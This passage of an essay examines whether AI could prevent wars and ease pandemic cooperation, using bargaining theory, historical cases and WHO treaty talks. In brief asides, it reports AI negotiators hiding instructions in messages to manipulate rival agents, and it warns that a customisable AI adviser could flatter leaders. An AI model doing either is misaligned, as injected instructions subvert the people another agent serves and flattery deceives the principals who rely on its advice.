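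The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. A might want a collapse to leave it with 40 and B with 20, while B might want the reverse, so they would again have to bargain over shares. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that make their usual demands and, if those clash, look for an outcome that both parties prefer to the clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, under certain conditions, each party would choose to use such a program, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. One condition is that neither party expects a non-participating rival to punish it for participating. The original proof also assumed that neither party could influence the other by committing first, so the result may not hold in a race to commit.

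Sauerberg and Oesterheld make improvements possible in more cases by allowing side payments. In one of their examples, two players who both refuse to back down would get −9 each. Their scheme raises this to −2 and makes every other outcome at least as good for both players, without changing the structure of the game. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did. Somebody would still have to enforce a payment between governments, or a promise to respect the result of a simulated war, which the Center on Long-Term Risk gives as another example.

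These schemes reduce the waste from failed bargaining but deliberately leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. A side that could expect 60 before can still expect 60, so the schemes offer little to anyone who thinks the original division was unjust.

### Why lasting deals are harder to settle

So far the damage has come from incompatible demands made at the same time, but states more often wait for the other side to give way. Fearon (1998) showed that patience makes treaties easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out. Suppose A's preferred treaty would give it 0.2 more each year than B's preferred treaty. If A discounts the future at 5% a year, the difference is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4. At 2%, it is worth 10. An AI that could enforce a treaty for centuries would make the choice of treaty matter even more.

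Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in 1967 only when American negotiators' authority was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

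He reads the early Cold War arms race similarly. Monitoring was a real obstacle in the 1950s, but some American leaders also thought they could get better terms by waiting. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Better missile counts would not have changed that reasoning.

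The evidence is only suggestive. Fearon acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements, and he didn't have room for a systematic test. Real negotiators can also offer compromises, while his model allows only two fixed deals. Even that model doesn't always produce long waits. In one example, where going without a deal is very harmful, the parties agree within a year 63% of the time. Tingley later found another setting in which repeated dealings made outcomes less efficient, although most experiments have found that repeated dealings help.

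Fearon also warns against concluding from past negotiations that enforcement rarely matters. Governments seldom bargain seriously over a treaty they expect to fail, so the talks historians can study are mostly those where enforcement looked possible. If AI made more treaties enforceable, more negotiations would begin, and more of them could get stuck on the terms. That would still be progress. In Fearon's model, each side does better on average than if no treaty could hold, because it can always concede at once.

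Shorter treaties might help governments agree sooner, since they have less reason to spend years arguing over terms that will last only five years. But a short treaty also gives each side less to lose by cheating, so it needs better monitoring.

### Finding a better deal

AI may be more useful when the parties have many issues to settle. Suppose A and B dispute a fishery and a strip of land. A values the fishery at 70 and the land at 30, and B values them the other way round. If they split both in half, each gets 50. If A takes the fishery and B takes the land, each gets 70. An AI could search hundreds of clauses for trades like this that human negotiators might miss.

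A and B would then have to divide the gains. A could demand the fishery and two-sevenths of the land, which would give it almost 79 and leave B with 50, no worse off than under the even split. B could make the opposite demand. Torges cites the political scientist Oran Young's argument that negotiators who don't know the full range of possible deals have a reason to explore it together, while those who do know it immediately compete for the deal that suits them best. An AI that showed each government exactly how much more it could get might therefore make agreement harder. A mediator could avoid some of this difficulty by proposing one good package without mapping out all the alternatives.

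The best-known experiments on AI mediation concern finding common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a question of public policy. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used the predictions to choose one. The members criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

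Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also tended to converge. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly demographically representative of the United Kingdom.

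A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators weren't professional diplomats. The system also couldn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. The bigger difference from a treaty negotiation is that the participants gave up no territory or anything else by endorsing a statement, and they had little reason to misstate their opinions in the hope of a better result. The experiments are good evidence that AI can draft statements that people with different opinions will accept, but they don't test whether it can persuade a government to accept a share of 40 when it hopes for 60.

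Negotiating agents face that problem directly. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some competitors also used tactics specific to AI, such as hiding instructions in messages to manipulate the other agent. An AI negotiator can thus enlarge the total or take more of it from the other side, depending on what its owner asks for. If both governments use better AI negotiators, neither may gain an advantage over the other, and they will still face the demand game.

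### Terms that follow power

When several efficient deals are available, power often decides which one is chosen. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this argument in a 1991 study of global communications. He found that governments disagreed about which efficient arrangement to choose, not that they had overlooked better ones. In radio broadcasting and satellite imaging, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, they created no common rules. They did create rules for allocating radio frequencies, because no state could settle the allocation alone, but those rules changed as national power shifted. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*, points to a similar argument by Jack Knight that power shapes social rules more than most economists believe.

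In Fearon's model, if neither side knows how much the other loses by waiting, the one that loses less holds out longer and tends to get its preferred deal. AI could therefore change the terms of a treaty without anyone threatening war. A country whose economy was booming because of AI could wait for years, while a poorer neighbour that needed access to the same technology could not. The party that could wait would also get its way in disputes over who gets vaccines first or who pays for cutting emissions.

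A settlement reached with the help of AI would therefore tend to reflect the power each party held at the time. Even the optimist who proposed giving the great powers' weapons to a shared AI concedes this. A fairness rule may not correct it. Splitting the savings from peace equally gives A 60 because A would probably win a war, and would give A 90 if its chance of winning rose to 0.9.

Enforcement by AI could also remove a protection that weaker parties have today. Fearon shows that very unequal deals are usually harder to enforce, because the side that gets little has less to lose by breaking them. A stronger state that wants a treaty to last therefore has some reason to offer better terms. If an AI could hold the weaker side to any treaty, the stronger side would no longer have this reason to offer better terms.

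Weaker countries therefore have reason to bargain early, while others still need their markets, factories or military help. The researcher Tom Davidson recommends that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is advancing quickly, above all by securing access to the best systems. He thinks US allies should be willing to turn to China if the United States doesn't offer them enough access for their security. Middle powers should then use their leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China overpower them. The great powers would give up less under this limit than by sharing the wealth equally, but inspectors would have to confirm that the system had the limit and would keep it.

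A weaker country would also have to decide how long the terms should last. If it expects to catch up, it should ask for an expiry date and bargain again when it is stronger. If it expects to fall further behind, even a poor settlement that lasts may be better than one it has to renegotiate later.

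## Which causes have led to actual wars

If AI could show rival governments each other's true strength and resolve, but couldn't bind them to promises or slow shifts in power, it would prevent only the wars that depend on hidden information. To estimate how many that is, we need to know why past wars began, but there are few cases to learn from. Lopez and Johnson (2017), in *The Determinants of War in International Relations*, put the rate at about one war a year for every 14,000 pairs of states.

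### How scholars assign a cause

Scholars often count a conflict as a war once it kills at least 1,000 people in battle within a year, but they have no similar rule for deciding why a war started. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand triggered World War I, but the great powers were already rivals. Scholars looking for the trigger will name a different cause from those looking for the underlying conditions, and both can be right.

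*Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) compares 103 wars between states since Napoleon's time and considers three main causes: differing expectations about the fighting, leaders' private interests, and commitment problems. Any one of these can be enough to start a war, but several may be present in the same war.

Because nobody can directly measure how much a past government feared decline, Weisiger measures how far the balance of power moved in the ten years before each war, using population, industrial output, energy use, and the size and cost of the armed forces. If one country went from twice as strong as the other to equally strong, the score is 0.5, and if the balance didn't change, it is 0. This sometimes gives the wrong answer. The Crimean War scores low because Britain feared a Russian seizure of Constantinople, which hadn't happened. Vietnam's war with Cambodia scores high, although there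 is no clear evidence that either side feared decline.

### A few wars do most of the killing

Weisiger also sorts wars by how long they lasted and how quickly people died in them:

| | Lasted up to a year | Lasted over a year |
|---|---|---|
| **High rate of deaths** | 29% of wars, 3% of battle deaths | 10% of wars, 86% of battle deaths |
| **Low rate of deaths** | 43% of wars, 2% of battle deaths | 18% of wars, 9% of battle deaths |

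Wars that followed large shifts in power tended to last longer, kill more people and cost more. They were also harder to settle. Among the other wars, heavier fighting led to quicker settlements. Weisiger argues that battles show who is stronger, so fighting tends to resolve the disagreement when a war starts over relative strength. In 1866 Prussia and Austria fought over which of them would dominate Germany. One battle decided the war, which lasted less than two months. A government that fears decline has no such reason to stop, because a few battles won't make its rival's promises more believable.

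As a rough illustration, suppose hidden information caused every war except the 10% that were both long and intense. Perfect information would then have prevented 90% of wars but only 14% of battle deaths. The real figures would differ, because leaders' private interests caused some of the smaller wars and hidden information contributed to some of the largest.

Powell also doubts that hidden information can explain long wars, because after a few years of fighting both sides generally know each other's abilities and determination well. Of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, 13 lasted at least three years. Civil wars are usually much longer, and 70 of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. But hidden information could still have started some of these long wars, in which case better information at the beginning might have prevented them.

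World War I shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Fearon uses it as an example of hidden information. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria to keep Germany from looking like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly whether it would fight, and the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning. But Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Better information would have prevented World War I if the war needed both causes, but not if fear of decline was enough by itself.

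Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together in history. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports that commitment problems sharply increased conflict between participants. When power was shifting, hidden information had no significant effect on conflict. These results support the view that many of the worst wars would still happen if only information improved, although people in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

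More information can make a war start sooner. In 1938 British officials were unsure how much territory Hitler wanted, and they made concessions hoping to satisfy him. Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight as this uncertainty faded. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. An AI that revealed Hitler's aims in 1938 might have led Britain to resist sooner, but it wouldn't have found a deal that both governments would accept.

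AI might do more to shorten such wars. Weisiger finds that a country that is attacked out of fear often concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature, and then refuses to negotiate. In the 1860s Paraguay attacked Brazil and Argentina because it feared their growing strength and cooperation. Its fears about Argentina were well founded, but Brazil didn't have the plans that Paraguay suspected. Brazil refused to make peace with Paraguay's government, and over half of Paraguay's people probably died. If a trusted AI had persuaded Brazil that Paraguay's fear was sincere, the two might have settled earlier, though Brazil would still have needed some assurance that Paraguay wouldn't attack again.

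Some scholars doubt that commitment problems cause many wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that if fighting eventually produces a settlement both sides can trust, they should have been able to reach it beforehand. If no such settlement exists, they face a fight to the finish, which should frighten them into a bargain in all but extreme cases. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) likewise says that the usual account of commitment problems doesn't explain how fighting solves them. One possible answer is that a successful attack can prevent the shift in power, which a treaty might not do. Gartzke's conclusion that wars caused by commitment problems are rare but intense fits Weisiger's figures, and rare wars can still account for most of the deaths.

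### Two readings of the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out early the next year. Weisiger attributes the war to the two sides' differing expectations about their relative strength or resolve. Iraq quickly made concessions once it learned from the fighting that it had been mistaken.

Fearon treats the same war as preventive. With Kuwait's oil, and perhaps Saudi Arabia's later, Iraq would have had much more influence over the world's oil supply. The United States feared the terms it would have to accept once Iraq was stronger, not an invasion of its own territory. Fearon cites an account in which Iraq's economic leverage was President George H. W. Bush's main concern at his first National Security Council meeting after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

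The war's short length doesn't show which reading is right. A preventive war can also end quickly if the attacker wins decisively, and driving Iraq out of Kuwait removed the leverage that Fearon describes. Both accounts may also be right, since fear of a stronger Iraq can explain why the United States wouldn't let it keep Kuwait, and misjudgment can explain why Iraq didn't leave when threatened. If so, an AI that convinced Saddam Hussein he would lose might have prevented the war, because an Iraqi withdrawal would also have removed the American fear. It would have had to persuade him before he had publicly committed too strongly to staying.

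### What spy satellites changed

Reconnaissance satellites offer a partial test of how better information affects conflict. In *Spying from Space*, the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke combined records of which countries had such satellites with data on military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Countries with the satellites were less likely to be the target of a major attack, they wrote in an article for the Lowy Institute. The result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

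Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. Unlike a human spy, a satellite can keep watching when everyone knows it is there, so an attacker knows that the target will see its army gathering. Secret intelligence can have the opposite effect. If state A discovers a weakness in state B's defences and mentions it in negotiations, B will repair it, so A may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it in an attack.

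This doesn't test the effect of hidden information alone, because surprise also creates commitment problems. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, neither side had secrets, but a satellite that gave B enough warning would still have reduced A's temptation to strike first, and so made a peaceful settlement easier to sustain. The first countries to have satellites were also rich, powerful and armed with nuclear weapons, so it's hard to say how much of their safety came from the satellites.

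Early in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces. Satellites largely solved this problem, according to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023).

The war in Ukraine shows the limits of satellite surveillance in preventing war. In early 2022, as Russian troops gathered at the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites could reveal what a country was doing but not why. They thought Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, might hesitate because he would need a larger invasion force without the advantage of surprise. Russia invaded anyway. In a later article for 360info, they noted that many observers had seen the build-up but suspected a bluff. They described the invasion as a failure of a deterrent that generally works, and credited satellite images with helping Ukraine find and destroy Russian armour. The brief war between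 Iran and Israel in June 2025 also took place in full view of commercial satellites, as the Middle East Forum's *The Glass Battlefield* describes.

AI that helps every country find troop movements in satellite images should strengthen the effect that Early and Gartzke found. But an AI that secretly searches a rival's networks for weaknesses is more like a human spy, because its discoveries lose their value once the rival learns of them. Satellites reveal little about a rival's AI software or its leader's resolve.

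### Preventing wars without predicting them

Gartzke's 1999 article argues that nobody can reliably predict which crises will become wars. Anything that both governments know, such as which has the larger army, will already have shaped their demands. That leaves each side's mistakes about the other, which the governments would correct if they could foresee them. Gartzke compares a government to an archer who adjusts for the wind but still can't put every arrow in the same place. Researchers can therefore identify many pairs of states that won't fight, but they should do little better than chance at predicting which of the remaining crises will end in war.

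In Gartzke's example, A and B have $100 to divide and an equal chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $50, with every amount in that range equally likely. Gartzke has A demand $75, the most B would accept if its cost were the average, $25. B fights if its cost is lower, so the chance of war is 50%.

But A can do better by demanding less. Demanding $75 gives it an average of $52.50, while demanding $65 gives it $54.50 and reduces the chance of war to 30%. The coin toss is therefore too pessimistic even in this example. The broader argument still holds, because A can't tell whether its opponent is among the 30% that will fight.

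Better information would make war less likely even if it never made individual wars predictable. Suppose an AI could tell A only whether B's cost of fighting was above or below $30. If it was above, A could demand $80 and B would always accept. If it was below, A's best demand would be $55, with a one-in-six chance of war. The total risk of war would fall from 30% to 10%, although A still couldn't predict which crises in the lower range would end in war.

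Gartzke allows that someone with access to both governments' secrets might predict particular wars. An AI mediator could have that access. But if it gave A an accurate warning, A would probably reduce its demand and the war might not happen. Failed predictions could therefore mean that the mediator's warnings had prevented wars.

The argument also weakens much of the historical evidence about causes. The historian Geoffrey Blainey found that both sides were overconfident before many wars, but a list of wars can't show how often both sides were overconfident in crises that ended peacefully. Gartzke therefore prefers large samples that include crises that didn't lead to war. Even these samples can't show whether removing one cause would have prevented a particular war.

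### Leaders who gain while others pay

In the running example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and both sides prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. If A's leader bears none of the costs of war, the leader will insist on at least 0.6. That halves the bargaining range but still allows a deal. A deal becomes impossible if the leader also gains more than 0.1 from war. For example, if war would keep the leader in office, and that is worth 0.15 to the leader, the leader will insist on at least 0.75, but B will concede no more than 0.7.

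The 1982 Falklands War is the best-known suspected case of a government starting a war to distract people from problems at home. Weisiger argues that such wars stay limited because the leader has to persuade the public that fighting serves the country. As losses mount, the public learns that it does not, and the leader must settle or lose power. Across the wars in the study, leaders who faced stronger institutional constraints tended to settle sooner.

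An honest AI adviser could help if the leader's personal gain depended on winning. Argentina's leader didn't believe Britain would fight for the Falklands, and a correct forecast of defeat would have made the invasion much less attractive politically. But a leader who benefits from the fighting itself already knows the war will harm the country. In that case, advice would do more good if it reached legislators and voters, who could compare the government's claims with an independent estimate. A leader with something to hide would try to keep that estimate from them or classify the facts the AI needed.

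### Misjudgment and wishful thinking

Governments may also reach different conclusions from the same facts, because wars are complicated and because leaders believe what suits them. Blainey blamed patriotic fervour and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with people who agree with them. Such errors can make war much more likely. In Gartzke's example, if A wrongly thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and assumes that B agrees, its best demand appears to be $75 instead of $65, and the real chance of war rises from 30% to 50%.

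An unbiased adviser could reverse that increase. AI could simulate a campaign thousands of times, check old forecasts against what happened, and show a leader which assumptions the plan depends on. This seems the most promising use of an honest AI adviser, because the leader would usually gain from hearing the truth. The rival wouldn't have to reveal anything, although secrets would still limit the accuracy of the forecasts.

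Leaders don't always want honest advice, and an AI that is easy to customise could end up flattering them. Hitler's belief that Germany would decline unless it conquered most of Eastern Europe came from Nazi ideology. An honest adviser would have disputed it, but Hitler had no reason to keep an adviser who did. Accurate advice may also fail to prevent a war. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought the country had only an even chance of beating Russia, but its leaders attacked anyway because Russia wouldn't compromise. Better advice would probably have made more difference in Russia, whose leaders were almost certain they would win.

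### Honour and revenge

Some people may want to fight even when they expect to gain no territory or money. Weisiger gives this motive little weight, because people who enjoyed fighting would be at war far more often than states are. That is a good objection to explaining wars by a constant love of fighting, but a weaker one to explaining them by revenge, which people usually want only after a particular injury.

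Honour is also hard to distinguish from strategy. A small state that fights a war it expects to lose may be defending its honour, or it may want to show other states that it is hard to conquer. Fearon suggests the second explanation for Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union and the Chechens' resistance to Russia. If a small state could prove its determination another way, it would have less need to fight for its reputation, but such proof wouldn't satisfy people who thought surrender was shameful whatever others believed.

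An AI adviser might find terms that give the other side what it needs without a public humiliation, or point out that a demand for revenge will do the leader's own side more harm than the leader expects, but it can't show that honour is worth less than the leader thinks. A leader is more likely to accept help with the terms than criticism of the goal. Goals that sound absolute can change. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia long insisted on independence but accepted autonomy after the war turned against it. An adviser could have saved time by working out acceptable terms for autonomy before the movement was ready to consider them, but it might not have persuaded the movement to consider them sooner.

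## What blocks cooperation on pandemics

No government gains from a natural pandemic as it might from winning a war, so countries have more interests in common when facing a pandemic. They still fail to act together, for reasons that vary by stage. A government may hide an outbreak, refuse to share samples of the germ, or leave laboratories in poorer countries unfunded. A small group that releases a germ on purpose isn't party to any agreement.

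### Why a government might hide an outbreak

When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) uses a simple game to work out when a government in this position will report an outbreak.

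Suppose a government has found an outbreak. If it reports the outbreak, other countries impose travel and trade bans that do it 10 units of harm. If it hides the outbreak and others find out, it faces the bans and also loses their trust, for a total of 15 units. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding does 15p units of harm on average, so the government reports only if p is above two thirds. When p is 0.5, the expected harm from hiding is 7.5, so the government hides the outbreak. If AI surveillance raises p to 0.8, the expected harm rises to 12, so the government reports it.

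But the government also decides whether to look for outbreaks. Suppose that testing helps it contain the disease at home, which saves it 4. If it doesn't test, outsiders have no laboratory results to find, so they discover the outbreak only 40% of the time, with or without the AI. The country then suffers the bans, but nobody can accuse it of hiding anything. Its average costs are these:

| Choice | Without AI surveillance | With AI surveillance |
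|---|---|---|
| Test and report | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Test and hide | 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Do not test | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The AI leads the government to stop testing, rather than test and hide the result. The chance that the rest of the world learns of the outbreak falls from 50% to 40%, and the country's own patients are worse off.

AI could prevent this by detecting outbreaks that nobody has tested for, perhaps from wastewater on arriving aircraft. If it detected more than 60% of them, the government would lose more than 6 by not testing, so it would test and report. Other countries could also reward reports with aid, and with the AI in place, aid worth slightly more than 2 would be enough.

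Threats work less well, because the World Health Organization (WHO) can usually prove that a country hid an outbreak only after it has become an epidemic. By then, Laxminarayan and Malani argue, a further penalty adds little to what the country has already suffered. Bans based on mere suspicion work better, because a country that would face a ban anyway loses less by reporting. Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that WHO could offer to confirm negative test results. By the unravelling argument, a country that refused would then look suspicious. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011) adds that more accurate tests may not lead to more reports, because a country then loses more trade by reporting truthfully.

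Governments do seem to respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia tightened its vaccination rules for pilgrims, and countries with meningitis had reason to fear that Saudi officials would single out their citizens. Each year afterwards, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases. Most of them lay outside the region where meningitis is common, so their denials were easier to believe. In 1996 WHO began helping to arrange subsidised vaccines for countries that reported epidemics, and an additional 6.2% of countries started reporting each year.

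The rise is better evidence than the fall, which is only weakly significant when compared with the trend for measles. WHO standardised meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccines became available, which could also explain the rise. But standardisation should have had the most effect where the disease was common, and the rise was larger elsewhere. *Concealing Disease*, which examined how quickly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, also found that delays come from unwillingness to report as well as a lack of laboratories.

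### The response to Omicron

South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, as soon as its national laboratory had identified it. Other countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. WHO objected that only two countries there had detected the variant, while countries in other regions also had cases. In *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), the South African foreign ministry, DIRCO, called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill at finding new variants. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there, according to the article *Omicron*.

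*Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* reports that studies have repeatedly found that bans introduced after a variant is first detected come too late. But *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* found that restrictions can benefit public health, while warning that they may make countries reluctant to share what they find. Closing the border may therefore be sensible for a government's own people, which makes a promise to keep it open hard to believe. South Africa reported a variant without such a promise, so its case is clearer evidence that a country was punished for reporting than that the punishment affected other governments.

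The Ebola epidemic that began in 2026 in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Uganda has followed a similar course. In July the African Union's health agency asked the United States to lift its entry restrictions on Uganda. Uganda had gone a month without a new confirmed case, and the agency praised its ability to report quickly (Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026)). In October a traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Nigeria. Uganda then barred people who had been in the DRC from transiting through its territory, according to allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026).

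### What automated detection has achieved

Software has been finding outbreaks in the news for more than 20 years. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) credits the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans media reports, with the first alert about SARS in China's Guangdong province. ProMED, a non-profit network, was among the first to notice the outbreak in Wuhan that became the COVID-19 pandemic. Since 2017 WHO has run a platform that gathers signs of disease from open sources, and has used it to follow rumours about Zika and map news about COVID-19.

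Newer AI can read more sources in more languages, so it should do at least as well. But a list of successes doesn't show how many outbreaks the software missed or how many false alarms it raised. False alarms can lead to bans on a country that has no outbreak. Laxminarayan and Malani also see an advantage in them, because a country under false suspicion has more reason to invite inspectors.

Outsiders who learn from an alert that people are falling ill still need samples, patient records and access to hospitals. China did not report the SARS outbreak to WHO until February 2003 and kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong until April. Lencucha and Bandara note that governments' control over information also limits WHO's newer platform.

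AI can therefore probably make large outbreaks hard to hide, but it can't by itself make it in a country's interest to report them. The secrecy comes largely from a commitment problem, because countries can't trust that a report will bring them more help than harm. Under international rules, governments are already supposed to report serious outbreaks within 24 hours and avoid excessive travel bans, but Lencucha and Bandara cite a finding that over 30% of governments violated the travel recommendations during an earlier Ebola outbreak.

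### Samples in return for vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of a new germ, and the countries that supply them want some of the vaccines. In the 2000s Indonesia stopped sharing samples with WHO's laboratory network after learning that companies were patenting modified strains of a bird flu virus it had supplied. The United States replied that every country had a duty to share samples without preconditions. In 2011 WHO introduced a framework for flu viruses that promised fairer access to the resulting vaccines.

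The Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this kind of exchange. It can't operate yet because countries haven't finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They missed a May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. In November they reaffirmed that they aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

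*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, countries or regions would keep control of samples and raw data, and companies would accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer different routes of access. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network that WHO would coordinate. They differ on who holds the material and when a user's obligations begin.

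More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. Nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of a negotiating round in September 2026 supported them (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's chief negotiator has criticised this approach as "transactional". Buder explains that the EU and other industrialised countries fear that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and push users to get their data elsewhere.

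Some of these disputes are about shares, and others are about whether the vaccines will arrive:

| Question | What many developing countries want | What the EU or other rich countries want | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outbreaks bring benefits? | Benefits from the early stages of an outbreak | Some want the germs without promising products that early | Shares |
| Who has to contribute? | Obligations on users from the start | Lighter duties for early research and small companies | Shares |
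| When are the terms settled? | Standard contracts before access | More flexibility | Trust |
| Who holds samples and data? | The countries or regions that supply them | Existing laboratories and databases | Mostly trust |

The last question is partly about trust, because a country that keeps its samples can withhold them if earlier promises fail. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the November talks Algeria, speaking for the African bloc, warned that countries would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". They have some reason for doubt. According to *The End of the Beginning?*, scientists in southern Africa shared their Omicron data early, but patients there were often the last to benefit from vaccines adapted to the variant. A developing-country delegate said in *WHO Member States proceed carefully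 with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) that countries could not accept a duty to share germs while rich countries rejected access contracts and early benefits.

The current Ebola epidemic raises both questions. The virus behind it has no licensed vaccine, and the DRC has shared the samples and sequences that developers need. Moderna has promised at least 500,000 doses to low- and middle-income countries if its vaccine is approved. But Think Global Health's *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2026) notes that nobody has said how many the DRC will get, when, or at what price.

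Distrust can make a dispute over shares look larger than it is. If a country thinks it has a 40% chance of receiving 100,000 promised doses, the promise is worth about as much to it as 40,000 guaranteed doses. If an enforceable contract raised that chance to 90%, companies could promise 45,000 doses, less than half as many, without leaving the country worse off. The two sides would still disagree about the number, and Fearon's work on treaties suggests they would bargain harder over terms they expected to last.

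AI could help trace who uses a sample. Both proposals would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequences, and AI might recognise a sequence in a finished product even if somebody had removed the identifier. But the most damaging breach in a pandemic might be a government openly keeping the vaccines made on its territory for its own people. To guard against that, countries that supply samples would need something the government couldn't withhold, such as stockpiles or factories in their own regions. Binding promises would therefore help the annex more than better information would.

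AI could also weaken the suppliers' bargaining position. If companies could design a good vaccine from a sequence taken from one infected traveller, they would need the country where the outbreak began less. Pakistan has responded to a version of this argument in the talks, saying that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. That is true today, but suppliers may get better terms now than they will once AI makes their samples easier to replace.

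### Paying for the weakest country

In early 2003, a Guangdong doctor with SARS spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people. By May, the disease had reached 30 countries. When a disease spreads this easily, the country least able to contain an outbreak can determine the risk for everyone else.

The free-riding problem changes when protection depends on every country taking part. In the earlier example, each country gained by leaving the others to pay for surveillance stations. Now suppose that ten countries can each pay 3 for good surveillance, but the protection, worth 6 to each, exists only if all ten pay. A country that drops out saves 3 and loses 6, so nobody wants to drop out if the others are paying. But each country may doubt that the others will pay, and paying is worthwhile only if the chance that they all will is above 50%. If a country thinks each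 of the other nine has a 95% chance of paying, the chance that all nine will pay is 63%, so it should pay. At 90% each, the chance falls to 39%, and the country would rather save its money. Because the countries need reassurance more than punishment, AI that could confirm that laboratories abroad were working would help.

One of the ten countries may also be too poor to join. Lencucha and Bandara point out that preparing for new diseases can take money and staff away from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. If the poorest country values the protection at only 1 for this reason, it will spend 3 only if the others give it at least 2. Any one of the other nine could pay that 2 alone and still come out 1 ahead, but each would rather another country paid, so the free-riding problem returns.

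A country with good hospitals can limit the damage from an outbreak that starts abroad, which gives rich countries a reason to spend at home first. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, reports that health officials and drug company executives at an October 2026 conference urged governments to treat preparedness as national security instead of optional health spending. This might produce larger budgets, but a defence ministry may prefer a stockpile at home to a laboratory in a poor country. International funding has problems too. Lencucha and Bandara say that the World Bank's emergency fund paid out slowly during COVID-19 and had conditions that some considered too strict. Laxminarayan and Malani warn that subsidies for disease surveillance may mostly replace what recipients would have spent themselves.

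AI could remove the need for a subsidy if it cut the poorest country's cost below 1. Software can make test results cheaper to interpret, but somebody still has to collect the samples. When Omicron appeared, WHO wanted African countries to double their sequencing from an average of 75 samples a week to 150, and said laboratories needed enough staff and testing materials. Money will therefore probably remain the main obstacle, unless AI also does much of the physical work or makes countries rich enough to afford it easily.

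### When somebody releases a germ on purpose

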